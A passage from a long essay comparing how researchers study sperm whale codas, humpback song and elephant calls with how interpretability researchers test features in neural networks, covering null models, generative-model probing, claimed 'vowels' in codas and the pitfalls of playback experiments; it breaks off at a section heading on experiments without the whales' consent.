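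These are good reasons to doubt that word frequencies in language arise the way the monkey's do. But Zipf's law still isn't good evidence of language, because a meaningless process can produce something very close to it. A more relevant null model for humpback song would shuffle the sounds within each song and apply the same segmentation method. This would show how much of the power law comes from the method.

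Menzerath's law has a similar problem, which matters more for codas. If every coda lasted exactly one second, codas with more clicks would have shorter intervals between clicks. The average interval would be one second divided by the number of intervals, which is Menzerath's law with *b* = −1. Whales could therefore produce this pattern just by keeping their codas to a standard length.

Youngblood tried a null model based on this idea. It builds artificial sequences by drawing parts at random until their total duration roughly matches that of a real sequence. Longer parts fill that duration sooner, so sequences that contain them have fewer parts. Twelve of the 16 species followed Menzerath's law more strongly than their artificial sequences did, but none of the 51 languages did. Youngblood concluded that the null model was too strict and gave the whale result little weight. That seems reasonable,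 because the model takes its total durations from real sequences. If speakers or whales keep those durations short to save effort, the null model already includes some of the efficiency it is supposed to lack.

### Efficiency and learning, but not content

The laws may still help explain why a code has the form it does. In the example of the four calls, giving the common calls the short durations saved a third of the time. There is experimental evidence that this pattern can arise without any communication. In *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, people reproduced sequences that were random at first, and each generation copied the previous generation's versions. The random sequences did not follow the law of abbreviation, but the copies soon did. The correlation between frequency and length averaged −0.31, about as strong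 as in natural languages. The participants were only copying, so the likely cause is that some sequences were easier to produce.

Arnon and colleagues emphasise learning instead. Units are easier to learn when their elements tend to occur together and some units are much more common than others, so a song may acquire these properties as each generation of whales learns it from the last. This would explain why humpback song and language share these properties, even if the songs don't mean anything. In ScienceAlert's *Whale Songs Have Eerie Similarities to Human Speech, New Studies Find*, Ellen Garland, who worked on the humpback study, says that whale song lacks the semantic meaning of language and may be more like music.

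None of the three laws depends on what the units mean. Swapping pairs of equal-length words throughout a newspaper, such as "dog" and "tax", would turn the articles into nonsense, but the word frequencies and lengths would still follow the same laws. Shane Gero of Project CETI asked in National Geographic whether these "linguistic laws" are "simply biological laws". In codas, Menzerath's law is at most evidence that whales keep longer ones compact.

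### Predicting the next coda

Frequency counts also ignore order. To study it, Sharma and colleagues trained neural networks to predict codas from earlier ones, using recordings and behavioural data from the eastern Caribbean. *WhaleLM* compares models trained on the real data with baselines trained on altered versions of it. If a model trained on scrambled codas predicted just as well, their order would carry no information that the model could use. The researchers found that order did matter, and that up to eight previous codas in an exchange improved the predictions.

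*Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* reports that, in pairs of whales, up to ten codas from one whale helped to predict the next coda from the other. The useful measurements included the coda's duration, its first two inter-click intervals and the delay between codas.

WhaleLM also predicted behaviour from codas. R&D World reports 72% accuracy for what the whales were doing at the time and 86% for what they did next. These percentages mean little without a baseline. If whales dived after 14% of exchanges, a program that always predicted "no dive" would also be right 86% of the time. A more demanding baseline would use the time since the whale last surfaced. If that predicted dives equally well, the codas would not improve the prediction. Even if they did improve it, they might only be a cue that a whale is getting ready to dive, not a message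 about diving.

Researchers can also easily overestimate how far back the dependence goes. Sinha and Chavan point out that pooling different exchanges can make older codas look informative when they aren't. Suppose coda A makes up 90% of one exchange and 10% of another equally long one, and within each exchange every coda is independent of those before it. In the pooled data, the chance that the next coda is A is 82% after one A and 89% after two. The second A improves the prediction only because it makes the codas more likely to be from the first exchange.

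*Music of the Deep* (2026) sorted codas into 32 forms by sound and found that knowing the previous two codas instead of one improved prediction by 0.090 bits per coda. The researchers then rearranged the codas within each stretch of recording but kept all the neighbouring pairs. For example, A B A C A can become A C A B A, which contains the same four pairs. Most of the improvement remained. It was only 0.0156 bits larger in the real recordings than in the rearranged ones, and this difference was not statistically significant after correction for 21 tests (*p* = 0.080).

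Another test in the same paper did find significant extra structure (0.170 bits), but it compared the codas with a fitted model rather than with rearranged recordings. The evidence for dependence beyond the previous coda is therefore mixed, but it doesn't contradict WhaleLM, which used the timing of clicks rather than their sound. It would still be worth checking how much of the eight-coda result remains when the comparison data keep the same neighbouring pairs.

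### Features in untrained networks

One possible null model for sparse autoencoders is a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They replaced the weights with random numbers of a similar size. In one version they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer), and in another they randomised those too. They also tested the models as they were before training.

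A further control gave the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The same token therefore had a different input each time it appeared, so a feature should have had nothing consistent to describe.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on all these networks and sampled 100 features from each one. For each feature, a language model read texts that activated it and wrote a description. The model then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on the tokens marked in a text. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

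In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for trained and random networks.

A sparse autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" even in a random network, because the network starts from the same embedding whenever the word appears and some trace of that embedding survives through the layers. The description of the feature will be correct, but the feature comes from the text and not from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained network responded to a wider range in later layers,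 as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract.

So the networks differed, but the average description score did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find no learned features. Stability across seeds may be a better measure, since Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable features in an untrained network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the sparse autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they did the same to the encoder's directions, so that chance largely determined which texts activated a feature. In a looser version, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

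On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the looser version did nearly as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, and it explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85%. It also did about as well on a test of targeted edits, such as making the model output Japan as Paris's country but still output French as its language.

But a limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular target, but it can move until its similarity with that target is about 0.6 and still stay within the limit. The versions with fixed random directions are better null models, and they did worse. They explained about 60% of the variation and scored roughly 0.6 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary version. Only about 30% of the features with a random encoder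 had descriptions that scored above 0.7. So training does help, but a score of 0.6 on the editing test isn't evidence of learning.

### Choosing a null model

A structural measure is informative only to the extent that the real data show more structure than a suitable null model. Almost any recording of whales would show more structure than random clicks, so that comparison is too easy. A null model that includes part of what researchers are looking for is too strict, as Youngblood's probably was.

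A suitable null model for testing long-range order in codas would keep the whales, each whale's mix of coda types and the neighbouring pairs from real exchanges, and shuffle the rest within each exchange. Researchers would repeat the shuffle many times and run the full analysis on each version. They would also need enough independent recordings. *Music of the Deep* divided its recordings into four separate pools, and a test across them gave *p* = 0.0625, or 1 in 16. If each pool counts simply for or against the effect, this is the lowest value four pools can give, even when they all agree.

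A suitable null model for a claim about what a network has learned keeps the network's design and trained embeddings but replaces the weights in its layers with random ones of the same size. Researchers would train a sparse autoencoder on both networks with the same settings and compare the features as well as the average scores. A feature for "Tuesday" would probably appear in both networks, so it would not count as something the layers had learned. A feature for sarcasm that appeared only in the trained network would be much better evidence of learning in the layers.

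A null model shows what a method reports when there is nothing to find, but not what the method misses. To measure misses, researchers can put known features into artificial data and check how many the method recovers. Korznikov and colleagues did this with 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%.

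## Probing a generative model trained on codas

Researchers can use a null model to test a pattern only after they have thought to measure it. For decades, most measured the number and spacing of clicks in a coda. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, searched for other properties that might matter. They trained a neural network to imitate codas, then worked out which properties of the sound its inputs controlled. The work, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023, led some of the same researchers to examine the frequencies in real codas, where they found patterns that they compare to human vowels.

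### Three networks and a five-bit code

The model, a fiwGAN, is a kind of generative adversarial network, in which networks train against each other. Its generator turns a list of 100 numbers into a short sound. Its discriminator receives real codas and the generator's imitations, and learns to tell them apart. The generator learns to produce imitations that the discriminator classifies as real.

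A third network, the Q-network, gives the generator a second task. Of the generator's 100 inputs, 95 are noise, drawn at random between −1 and 1 for every sound. The other five are a code. During training each of these five bits is either 0 or 1, which gives 32 possible codes. The Q-network receives only the finished sound and has to recover the code behind it. One formula covers the training of all three networks:

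min(*G*, *Q*) max(*D*): *V*(*D*, *G*) − λ*L*(*G*, *Q*)

*V* increases as the discriminator, *D*, gets better at separating real codas from imitations, so training adjusts *D* to increase *V* and the generator, *G*, to reduce it. *L* is a lower bound on how much information the sound carries about the code. It increases as the Q-network, *Q*, recovers the code more reliably, and λ sets the weight given to *L*.

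The generator could make the code easy to recover by adding a click whenever the first bit is 1, and the output could still pass as real because real codas differ in their number of clicks. A beep would also make the code easy to recover, but real codas contain no beeps, so the discriminator would classify the output as fake. Beguš and colleagues argue that, with only five bits available, the generator should use them for the properties that matter most in producing convincing codas. They also point to earlier work on human speech, in which fiwGANs linked particular codes to particular words.

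The results on speech are encouraging, but the formula doesn't refer to meaning or to listeners. If somebody recorded the same speaker in two rooms, a fiwGAN could use a bit for the echo, which varies between the recordings and is easy to recover. A bit could track a whale's depth in the same way.

The training data were 2,209 codas recorded by tags on whales off Dominica, nearly all of them from one clan. The researchers used only the five most common types (1+1+3, 5R1, 5R2, 5R3 and 4R2), so no coda had more than five clicks. They also left out recordings in which other whales were too prominent.

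### Raising one bit at a time

Beguš and colleagues call their method causal disentanglement with extreme values. They drew 2,500 sets of noise values. For each set, they raised one bit of the code from −1 to 12.5 in 22 steps, kept the other four at 0, and measured the resulting sounds. They repeated this for each bit. Because the noise and the other four bits stayed fixed while one bit changed, any change in the sound must have come from that bit.

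Most of these doses lie outside the training range, which the researchers define as −1 to 1, although the code took only the values 0 and 1 during training. Within that range, several bits affected the number of clicks at once. At higher values most of these effects levelled off, which made each bit's main effect easier to see.

The first of their two main measures is the average treatment effect. If *Y* is the property they measure, *t* the value of the bit and *t*′ a baseline value, then

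average treatment effect = mean of *Y*(*t*) − mean of *Y*(*t*′),

with both means taken over the 2,500 sets. Suppose four sets of noise values give 4, 5, 5 and 6 clicks at a baseline of −1, and 6, 5, 6 and 7 clicks at 12.5. The means are 5 and 6, so the effect is one click.

The result depends on the baseline, and there is no obvious one to choose. The incremental effect avoids this problem by measuring the change from each step to the next. If δ is the size of a step, then

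incremental effect = mean of [*Y*(*t* + δ) − *Y*(*t*)] / δ.

Averaged over all the steps, this is roughly the total change divided by the total range. In the example, it would be 1/13.5, or about 0.07 clicks per unit increase in the bit.

The 2023 preprint by Beguš and colleagues gives the averages in the table. In the last two columns, "mean frequency" is the average of the frequencies in each click, weighted by their strength, and "variation" is how much that average differs between the clicks of a coda.

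| Bit | Clicks, whole range | Clicks, from 1 up | Mean frequency, from 1 up (Hz) | Variation, from 1 up (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.028 | −0.082 | 128.6 | −10.4 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 11.0 | −10.4 |
| 2 | −0.039 | −0.087 | 4.6 | −30.7 |
| 3 | −0.007 | −0.038 | −8.7 | 21.1 |
| 4 | −0.046 | −0.083 | −15.2 | −21.8 |

Over the whole range, bit 1 raised the number of clicks by 0.096 per unit, while the other four bits lowered it slightly. Beguš and colleagues conclude that bit 1 encodes the number of clicks. The effect is modest, at about 1.3 extra clicks between −1 and 12.5. From 1 upwards, bits 0, 2 and 4 lowered the count slightly more steeply than bit 1 raised it. The evidence for bit 1 is therefore that it alone raised the count and that the effects of the other bits levelled off. The other bits may have lowered the count only because the counting software misses some clicks in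 noisier sounds.

Bit 1 also brought the clicks closer together and made their spacing more regular. Both effects appeared at every click count from 2 to 11, so they weren't simply a result of fitting more clicks into the same time. Real codas with more clicks also tend to be more regular and more closely spaced.

Some of the generator's sounds even resembled 9R, a real coda type with nine evenly spaced clicks that was absent from the training data. Beguš and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had inferred a rule about codas, but there are more mundane explanations. Four of the five training types were already evenly spaced, and a longer version of any of them would look like 9R. The generator could also have picked up extra clicks from traces of other whales in the training recordings. And according to the preprint, when a noisy sound could be read in several ways, the software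 selected the most evenly spaced reading, although the researchers report that their conclusions do not depend on the software's exact settings.

The other two findings were new. Bit 0 raised the mean frequency by about 129 Hz for each unit above 1, while no other bit changed it by more than about 15 Hz, a much clearer separation than the one for clicks. Only bit 3 increased the variation between clicks, but some other bits had not yet levelled off, so the evidence for this finding is weaker.

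### How much the bits can show

Beguš and colleagues repeated the click count with new noise values and got almost the same curve. An earlier snapshot of the model used the same bit. They also trained a separate model, based on decision trees, to predict each property from all 100 inputs, and its predictions depended mostly on the expected bits.

These checks all concern a single trained generator. The researchers also trained a second one from scratch, with a six-bit code. In that generator, bit 0 encoded the number of clicks, with some involvement from bit 4. The numbering of the bits is arbitrary, as expected from Locatello and colleagues' proof that unlabelled data alone cannot identify the right factors. Beguš and colleagues therefore claim only that a property such as the number of clicks tends to be concentrated in one direction. They show this for the number of clicks but not for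 the two frequency properties, for which the evidence comes from one generator. Many features change between runs of a sparse autoencoder, so it would be good to see the frequency result replicated in ten generators.

The use of extreme values is a bigger worry. The sounds grew noisier as the bits' values rose, and the researchers stopped at 12.5 because their measurements were still consistent there. They argue, from earlier work on speech, that a bit's effect already exists within the training range and that extreme values only amplify it. But according to the preprint, bit 0's effect on mean frequency emerged only at values of around 5. Its average effect was also much smaller over the whole range (62 Hz) than from 1 upwards (129 Hz), so the mean frequency must have fallen between −1 and 1. It fell for the other bits as well, probably because the sounds at −1 were still close to noise.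 The clue that pointed to vowels therefore came from values well outside the generator's training range.

The method also requires researchers to name a property before testing it, and to measure it automatically in thousands of sounds. Bits 2 and 4 matched none of the listed properties. They may control something that nobody thought to measure, or have little effect.

The experiment shows what causes changes in the generator's output, not what matters to whales. The preprint's abstract conflates the two when it states that the method "suggests that sperm whales encode information" using these four properties. The 2026 version attributes the properties to the model instead and explicitly makes no claim about causes in whales.

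### Vowels and diphthongs in real codas

Beguš and colleagues followed up this lead in a 2025 study of real recordings. They took 1,375 codas recorded by tags on the whales that made them, kept roughly the first 15 milliseconds of each click, and joined these pieces together without the gaps. This made differences between codas easier to see and hear.

Beguš and colleagues' comparison with vowels depends on how people produce speech. The vocal folds vibrate to produce a series of pulses, and the mouth and throat strengthen some frequencies more than others. These stronger frequencies, called formants, make "ah" and "ee" sound different even when someone sings them on the same note. They propose that a whale's clicks correspond to the pulses, and that an air sac next to the lips in its nose strengthens some frequencies as the mouth and throat do.

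They found two kinds of coda, which they call a-codas and i-codas. Below 10,000 Hz, a-codas have one formant, at about 5,800 Hz on average, while i-codas have two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. The averages come from 724 a-codas and 397 i-codas by ten whales. Both kinds occur with the same rhythm, so a run of 1+1+3 codas that looks repetitive in the traditional notation may alternate between a-codas and i-codas.

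In some codas the formants also rise or fall from click to click. Beguš and colleagues call these diphthongs, after vowels that change partway through, such as the one in "cow". A whale named Fork produced four codas in a row, two rising, one falling and one level. If the air sac behaves like a simple closed tube, its main resonance is the speed of sound in air divided by twice its length. One of the codas drops from about 7,800 to 6,400 Hz between its first two clicks, which would require the sac to lengthen from 2.2 to 2.7 centimetres. That seems feasible for a whale, but exact measurements of the sac are lacking.

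The researchers' main argument that whales control the difference is that a coda rarely mixes the two kinds of click. In 78% of codas, all the clicks were of the same kind. If each click independently had a 65% chance of being a-type (roughly the proportion of a-codas), only 12% of five-click codas would match throughout. The similarity is clearly not due to chance, but it could come from deliberate control or from any condition that changes little in a second or two, such as the amount of air in the whale's nose.

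The labels also involved some judgement. One of the researchers sorted the codas by eye, and software then matched 80% to 100% of the labels, depending on the whale. But the team had chosen the software's settings for each whale to match the human labels as closely as possible, so an independent method would probably match fewer of them.

### Movement, echoes and arousal

A whale's movements or the position of the microphone could change the recorded frequencies. Beguš and colleagues therefore analysed only the tagged whale's own codas, so that the distance from nose to microphone stayed nearly constant. They found practically no correlation between the frequency of the spectral peaks and the whale's heading or roll (0.002 and 0.01), and a weak one with the tilt of its body (−0.26). They also compared simultaneous recordings of 17 codas from two tags, one on the whale making them and one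 on another whale, and the recordings matched almost completely. This match is good evidence against an effect of the recording angle, though it comes from one session.

Depth is harder to dismiss. Its correlation is 0.59, which is not surprising because air in the sac should compress as the whale dives. The researchers reply that both kinds of coda occur at various depths, and that one whale made a falling coda and then a rising one while diving, so depth isn't the whole explanation. To find out how much depth does explain, one would have to predict a or i from depth for each whale and count the codas the prediction gets wrong.

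Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* reports stronger criticism from Luke Rendell, who was not part of the team and has studied sperm whales for over 30 years. He called the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense" and pointed out that each click consists of several pulses, which can add ripples to the frequencies in a recording and produce false peaks.

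The study's measurements partly resolve this. Two pulses produce ripples in the spectrum whose spacing is one divided by the delay between the pulses. The main pulses were 3.1 milliseconds apart on average, which gives ripples about 320 Hz apart, whereas the two formants of an i-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart. The researchers also used only the first pulse in their click-by-click analysis. But an echo arriving about 0.35 milliseconds after the direct sound could produce peaks with the right spacing. In water, it would have travelled about half a metre further, which is quite possible around an animal as large as a sperm whale. The echo would still have to appear in some codas but not others, and on both whales' tags. Beguš told Science News that the team had found the same pattern in recordings made by other laboratories with different equipment, which would be the most useful reply, but that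 result was unpublished at the time.

*How articulate are the whales*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the coda vowels are physical artefacts. In the comments, a reader objected that whales sometimes mix both kinds of click in quick succession, which suggests that they adjust something between clicks. This defence is awkward because Beguš and colleagues treat the *lack* of mixing as evidence of control. Unless researchers decide in advance how much mixing they would expect if whales control their clicks, either result can seem to be evidence of control.

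Even if the two kinds of coda are real, they may not carry a message. Stephanie King, another biologist outside the team, suggested in Science News that the pattern may reflect arousal, since an animal's alertness often affects its calls. Shane Gero, a co-author of the study, agreed that it might encode emotional state and said the team was collecting data on where the whales were and what they were doing.

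Rendell also objected that there is no evidence that whales respond to the difference. The 2025 study includes a transcript of exchanges between a whale called Pinchy and an untagged partner, which allows a rough check. It contains 17 pairs of clearly labeled codas that the two whales made within a second of each other. Ten pairs had matching vowels, and about eight would match by chance, given how often each whale used a and i. Sharma and colleagues found that whales match the durations of each other's codas. There is no sign yet that they also match vowels, although 17 pairs are too few to rule it out.

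Denise Herzing, who studies dolphins, fears that people will take the word "vowel" to mean something like human language, though she thinks the pattern is worth exploring. Beguš and colleagues call the term an analogy.

### Rules for coda vowels

Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues next asked whether a-codas and i-codas also follow patterns like those of human vowels (*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, 2026). They analysed over 1,100 codas from a group of 15 whales, according to Kemeny (*We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*, 2026). To study durations, they concentrated on 1+1+3 codas from four of the whales.

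The vowel depended partly on the rhythm. About half of the 1+1+3 codas were i-codas, but i-codas were less common in several other types, including 5R1 and 5R2. The a-codas were longer than the i-codas. The i-codas fell into a short and a long group in at least three of the four whales, while the a-codas did not. The whales also differed in pace, with Atwood's a-codas typically lasting 1.11 seconds and Pinchy's 1.28.

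Kemeny compares the short and long i-codas to vowels in Hungarian, where *bor* means wine and *bór*, with a longer vowel, means boron. But nobody has found that whales use the two lengths differently. The links between vowel, rhythm and duration would also fit King's suggestion. An excited whale might click faster and tense the muscles of its nose at the same time. Duration and formants would then be correlated in the recordings even if neither was a signal.

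Finally, Beguš and colleagues report that the first click of a coda was more likely to differ from the rest when the whale was switching between a and i than when it repeated the same vowel (*p* = 0.002). They compare this to coarticulation, in which speech sounds change depending on the sounds around them. Maël Leroux, a biologist outside the team, told Kemeny that this was among the results that struck him most. The result fits an air sac that takes time to change shape, whether or not the whale controls the change, so it is stronger evidence about how whales produce codas than about whether codas resemble language.

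### From model probe to fresh measurement

This research is strong because the vowel studies do not depend on the generator. Anyone who distrusts fiwGANs can look at the frequencies in the recordings. Researchers who study language models could also look for evidence that does not depend on the method that found a feature. If a feature seems to track how confident a writer sounds, they could have people who don't know about the feature rate new texts for confidence, then check whether how strongly the feature activates predicts the ratings.

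However, the 2025 study took its new measurements from codas recorded by the same project, in the same place and years, as the generator's training data. If the tags had distorted the frequencies, the generator could have learned the distortion, and the acoustic analysis would then have found it again. The follow-up shows a pattern in these recordings, but a study of another clan, with different tags and with the definitions of a and i fixed in advance, would better test whether the pattern comes from the whales.

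The 2025 paper describes itself as a "post hoc" analysis of a clue from the model, and later as a case in which an interpretability technique predicted an unknown fact. The first description is fairer, because the generator pointed to mean frequency and its variation within a coda but did not predict that codas would divide into those with one formant and those with two. The researchers found that division by looking at the codas themselves.

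The main limit on the whale work doesn't apply to somebody studying a network for its own sake, because their goal is to find causes inside the model. Extreme values are still a problem, including in language models, where researchers also push features far beyond their usual strength. The example of bit 0 suggests first checking whether the effect has the same direction at ordinary values. It would also help to train the generator on codas altered to have the same mean frequency. If setting a bit to 5 still seemed to control mean frequency, the method would be producing the effect.

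It is also hard to know how often a probe like this gives a useful lead. Here one of the new leads pointed to a pattern biologists had overlooked, but this is a single case, and researchers are less likely to write up leads that fail. Network researchers could measure the success rate much more easily by testing the probe on artificial data, as Korznikov and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders.

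## Playback to whales and intervention in networks

Recordings suggest that sperm whales might listen for features of a coda such as its tempo, an extra click at the end or its vowel-like frequencies. Testing this requires changing the sound and watching how a whale responds, which biologists do with playback. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they change a network's activations and look at the output. An intervention in a network takes seconds, while a playback may take a season at sea, but both can mislead in many of the same ways.

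### How a playback experiment works

Gero and colleagues' classifier could often identify which whale had made a 5R1 coda. To test whether whales can do the same, biologists could play a whale the 5R1 of a companion and, on another day, the 5R1 of a stranger from the same clan, and compare its responses.

Researchers should write down what they expect before the first trial, for example that the whale will answer the companion sooner. A whale can turn, dive, click, fall silent or approach, and researchers can time or count each response in several ways. If they compared twenty unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the whales could not tell the codas apart.

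The stranger's coda is the control, so it should match the companion's in loudness, background noise, recording equipment and everything else except the caller. Silence would be a poor control because a whale may react to any sudden click. *Studying Marine Mammal Cognition in the Wild* (Deecke, 2006) describes an early case in which biologists played killer whale calls to belugas in an Alaskan river to keep them away from young salmon. The belugas strongly avoided the calls and took little notice of noise or music. They also responded to artificial tones that pulsed at random, so their avoidance of the calls does not prove that they recognised a predator.

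People who score the responses should not know which sound the whale heard. It is often unclear whether a whale has turned towards a speaker, and a scorer who expects a turn is more likely to see one.

A whale may also hear a difference without reacting to it. To test for this, researchers can play one kind of call until the animal stops responding (habituation) and then play a changed call. For example, they could play a-codas until a whale no longer answers, then an i-coda with the same rhythm. If the whale starts answering again, it has probably noticed the change. They would also need to play an a-coda the whale had not heard before, since any new recording might revive its interest. This would test whether whales hear the difference between the two "vowels", but not what the difference means to them.

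### Twenty trials with two recordings

Suppose researchers want to know whether whales answer their own clan's codas more often than another clan's. They play one recording from the whales' own clan to ten whales and one recording from another clan to ten other whales. Eight whales answer the first recording and two answer the second. A standard test gives *p* = 0.023, which looks like good evidence.

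But the test only shows that whales respond differently to these two recordings. The first might be louder, or the second might have a boat engine in the background, and all ten whales in each group would have heard the same flaw. Even if clan made no difference, one recording would probably get more answers than the other, and half the time it would be the one from the whales' own clan. The twenty trials test only two calls, so they are very weak evidence about clans. Counting them as twenty independent tests of the effect of clan is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication.

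The remedy is to use more recordings, preferably from different whales and days. If clan doesn't matter and there are four recordings from each clan, the chance that all four from the whales' own clan would draw stronger responses than all four from the other is 1 in 70. Playing twenty recordings once each would be better still, and the whales would hear no more sound than before.

Pseudoreplication was a common mistake in early work. Deecke's survey covers 46 field playback studies of marine mammals, 25 of them on whales, dolphins and porpoises. Deecke classified nine of these 25 as having avoided pseudoreplication or corrected for it. Eight of the 25 studied the function of the animals' own calls, and none of those eight avoided or corrected for it.

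One of those eight is *Sound Playback Experiments with Southern Right Whales (Eubalaena australis)* (Clark and Clark, 1980). The whales approached the speaker and called frequently when it played the sounds of other right whales, but swam away when it played water noise or 200 Hz tones. These controls rule out the possibility that the whales approach any sound. According to Deecke, however, the experiment used only one playback sequence for each kind of sound, so something peculiar to one sequence could have attracted the whales.

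### Elephants that may have names

*African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues, 2024) deals with most of these problems well. The researchers collected 469 rumbles in Kenya, from 101 callers to 117 receivers, and inferred from the situation whom each call was for. For instance, the receiver might be the only adult in the family who was separated from the caller.

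A classifier then predicted the receiver from the sound of the call. It was right for 27.5% of the 437 calls whose caller was known, compared with 8% when the researchers shuffled the acoustic measurements. Each elephant in the data called to only a few others, so the classifier could have predicted the receiver by identifying the caller's voice. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared calls from the same caller. Calls to the same receiver were more alike than calls to different receivers, even when the receivers had the same type of relationship to the caller.

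To find out whether elephants use this information, the researchers played calls to 17 of them. Each test call was one that another elephant had originally addressed to the subject. The control was a call from the same caller to a different elephant, so the voice was the same in both. Most recordings served as the test call for one elephant and the control for another, so a more exciting recording would have raised both sets of responses. No recording had the same role for more than one elephant.

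The team waited at least a week between playbacks to the same animal and made sure the original caller was out of sight and more than 180 metres away. Nobody who watched or scored the trials knew which calls were tests until all the scoring was finished.

The elephants responded more strongly to test calls, which had been meant for them, than to control calls. At any given moment, an elephant that had not yet approached the speaker was nearly nine times as likely to do so after a test call as after a control. It was also over seven times as likely to start calling, and it made 2.4 times as many calls. One elephant called eight times and approached after the test call, but called only once and did not approach after the control. Only one elephant clearly responded more strongly to the control.

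Pardo and colleagues compared five measures without correcting for the number of comparisons. The two measures of how alert the elephants were showed no clear difference. A cautious correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the results for approaching (*p* = 0.009) and starting to call (*p* = 0.005) would still be significant. For an experiment with 17 wild animals, I think this is strong evidence that the calls contain something specific to the receiver and that the receiver notices it.

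It is weaker evidence that the calls contain names. When the classifier was tested on callers it hadn't been trained on, it identified the receiver 1.1% of the time, no better than chance. Calls from different callers to the same elephant were slightly more alike than expected, so they may share some element. Yossi Yovel, a zoologist at Tel Aviv University, told National Geographic that fewer than 500 calls is a very small sample for such a study, and that more than one caller should use the same name for an elephant. In The Conversation, the researchers say they don't know where in a rumble the name would be.

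An elephant might also call to each of its relatives in a particular manner, as people do. The listener could then recognise how its mother usually calls to it, even if the call contained no name. Researchers could test this if they could isolate the supposed name and put it into another elephant's voice. The listener should still respond if the sound is a name, but probably wouldn't if it had only been recognising its mother's manner of calling.

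### A humpback called Twain

A 2021 exchange with a humpback whale in Alaska is much weaker evidence. *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, 2023) reports that a research team recorded a "whup", which is thought to be a contact call, from a group of nine whales. The next day, the team broadcast it 38 times in 20 minutes to an adult female called Twain, who had been in that group. She stayed within about 100 metres of the boat and called 36 times. The team recorded no whups in the 20 minutes before or after, so the broadcast probably prompted her to call.

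The SETI Institute announced that Twain had "responded to each playback call" and matched the variations in timing, but the team had broadcast the call three times before she first answered. The matching is also hard to interpret because the experimenters were adjusting their timing to hers. If a whale called every 30 seconds and the experimenters always replied after 15, the gaps on both sides would match without the whale adjusting anything.

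Twain's calls were closer together when she was answering the broadcast than when she wasn't, but this may be largely due to how the team defined an answer. A call did not count as an answer if she had surfaced to breathe just before it, and the time spent breathing would lengthen the gap before that call.

The team used no control sound and chose the analyses afterwards. Playbacks of archived whups on other days (15 in all) got no such response. McCowan suggests that the successful recording worked because it came from a whale Twain knew, or even from Twain herself. This would be worth testing, but it would take many recordings of familiar and unfamiliar whales, because one success with one call and one whale can't rule out other explanations, including Twain's mood that day.

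### Playing codas to sperm whales

Biologists have already played codas to sperm whales. Rendell and Whitehead described one such experiment in a short 2005 note, *Coda playbacks to sperm whales in Chilean waters*. Deecke classifies it as pseudoreplicated because it reused a few playback sequences, or the same animals, for several trials. Any response would be difficult to attribute to a type of coda. The meaning of codas is still unknown.

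Playback is difficult partly because suitable sounds are hard to find. In a natural recording, a coda's rhythm comes with a particular caller, set of frequencies and background. Researchers could, in principle, synthesize a coda that changes only one of these.

*WhAM* (Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates such codas. The researchers started with VampNet, a network trained on nearly 800,000 pieces of music, and trained it further on animal sounds and then on about 10,000 codas. VampNet turns a sound into a sequence of tokens, hides some of them and fills the gaps with plausible replacements. Given a real coda, WhAM produces a variation on it, and given a walrus call, it produces something like a coda. The researchers call this translation, but only in the acoustic sense, since WhAM does not carry over meaning.

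WhAM's imitations of codas are good but imperfect. Five experts listened to 30 pairs of one real and one synthetic coda and picked out the synthetic one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Looking at pictures of the sound raised their accuracy only to 83%. When they judged clips one at a time, they mistook 36% of the real codas for synthetic ones. Fishman, in *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*, reports that WhAM's versions of four other species' sounds were "indistinguishable from the real thing", which is true of a statistical comparison between whole sets of sounds but not of what experts can hear.

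Some of the flaws in WhAM's codas could matter to a whale. The experts noticed clicks that started and stopped too abruptly, and one thought the timing was more like sonar than like codas. That comment led the researchers to discover some sonar in their training data. WhAM also encodes sound with a system designed mainly for human music, which may lose the vowel-like frequencies. Paradise and colleagues accept that WhAM's codas may not yet be good enough for playback. If a whale ignored one, researchers could not tell whether it was because of the message or the quality of the imitation.

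Paradise and colleagues also tested whether WhAM's activations contain useful information. A small classifier trained on them identified a coda's vowel 85% of the time, compared with 66% for always choosing the more common vowel. But activations from the original music network worked about as well, so this isn't evidence that WhAM learned anything about vowels from whales.

### Experiments without the whales' consent

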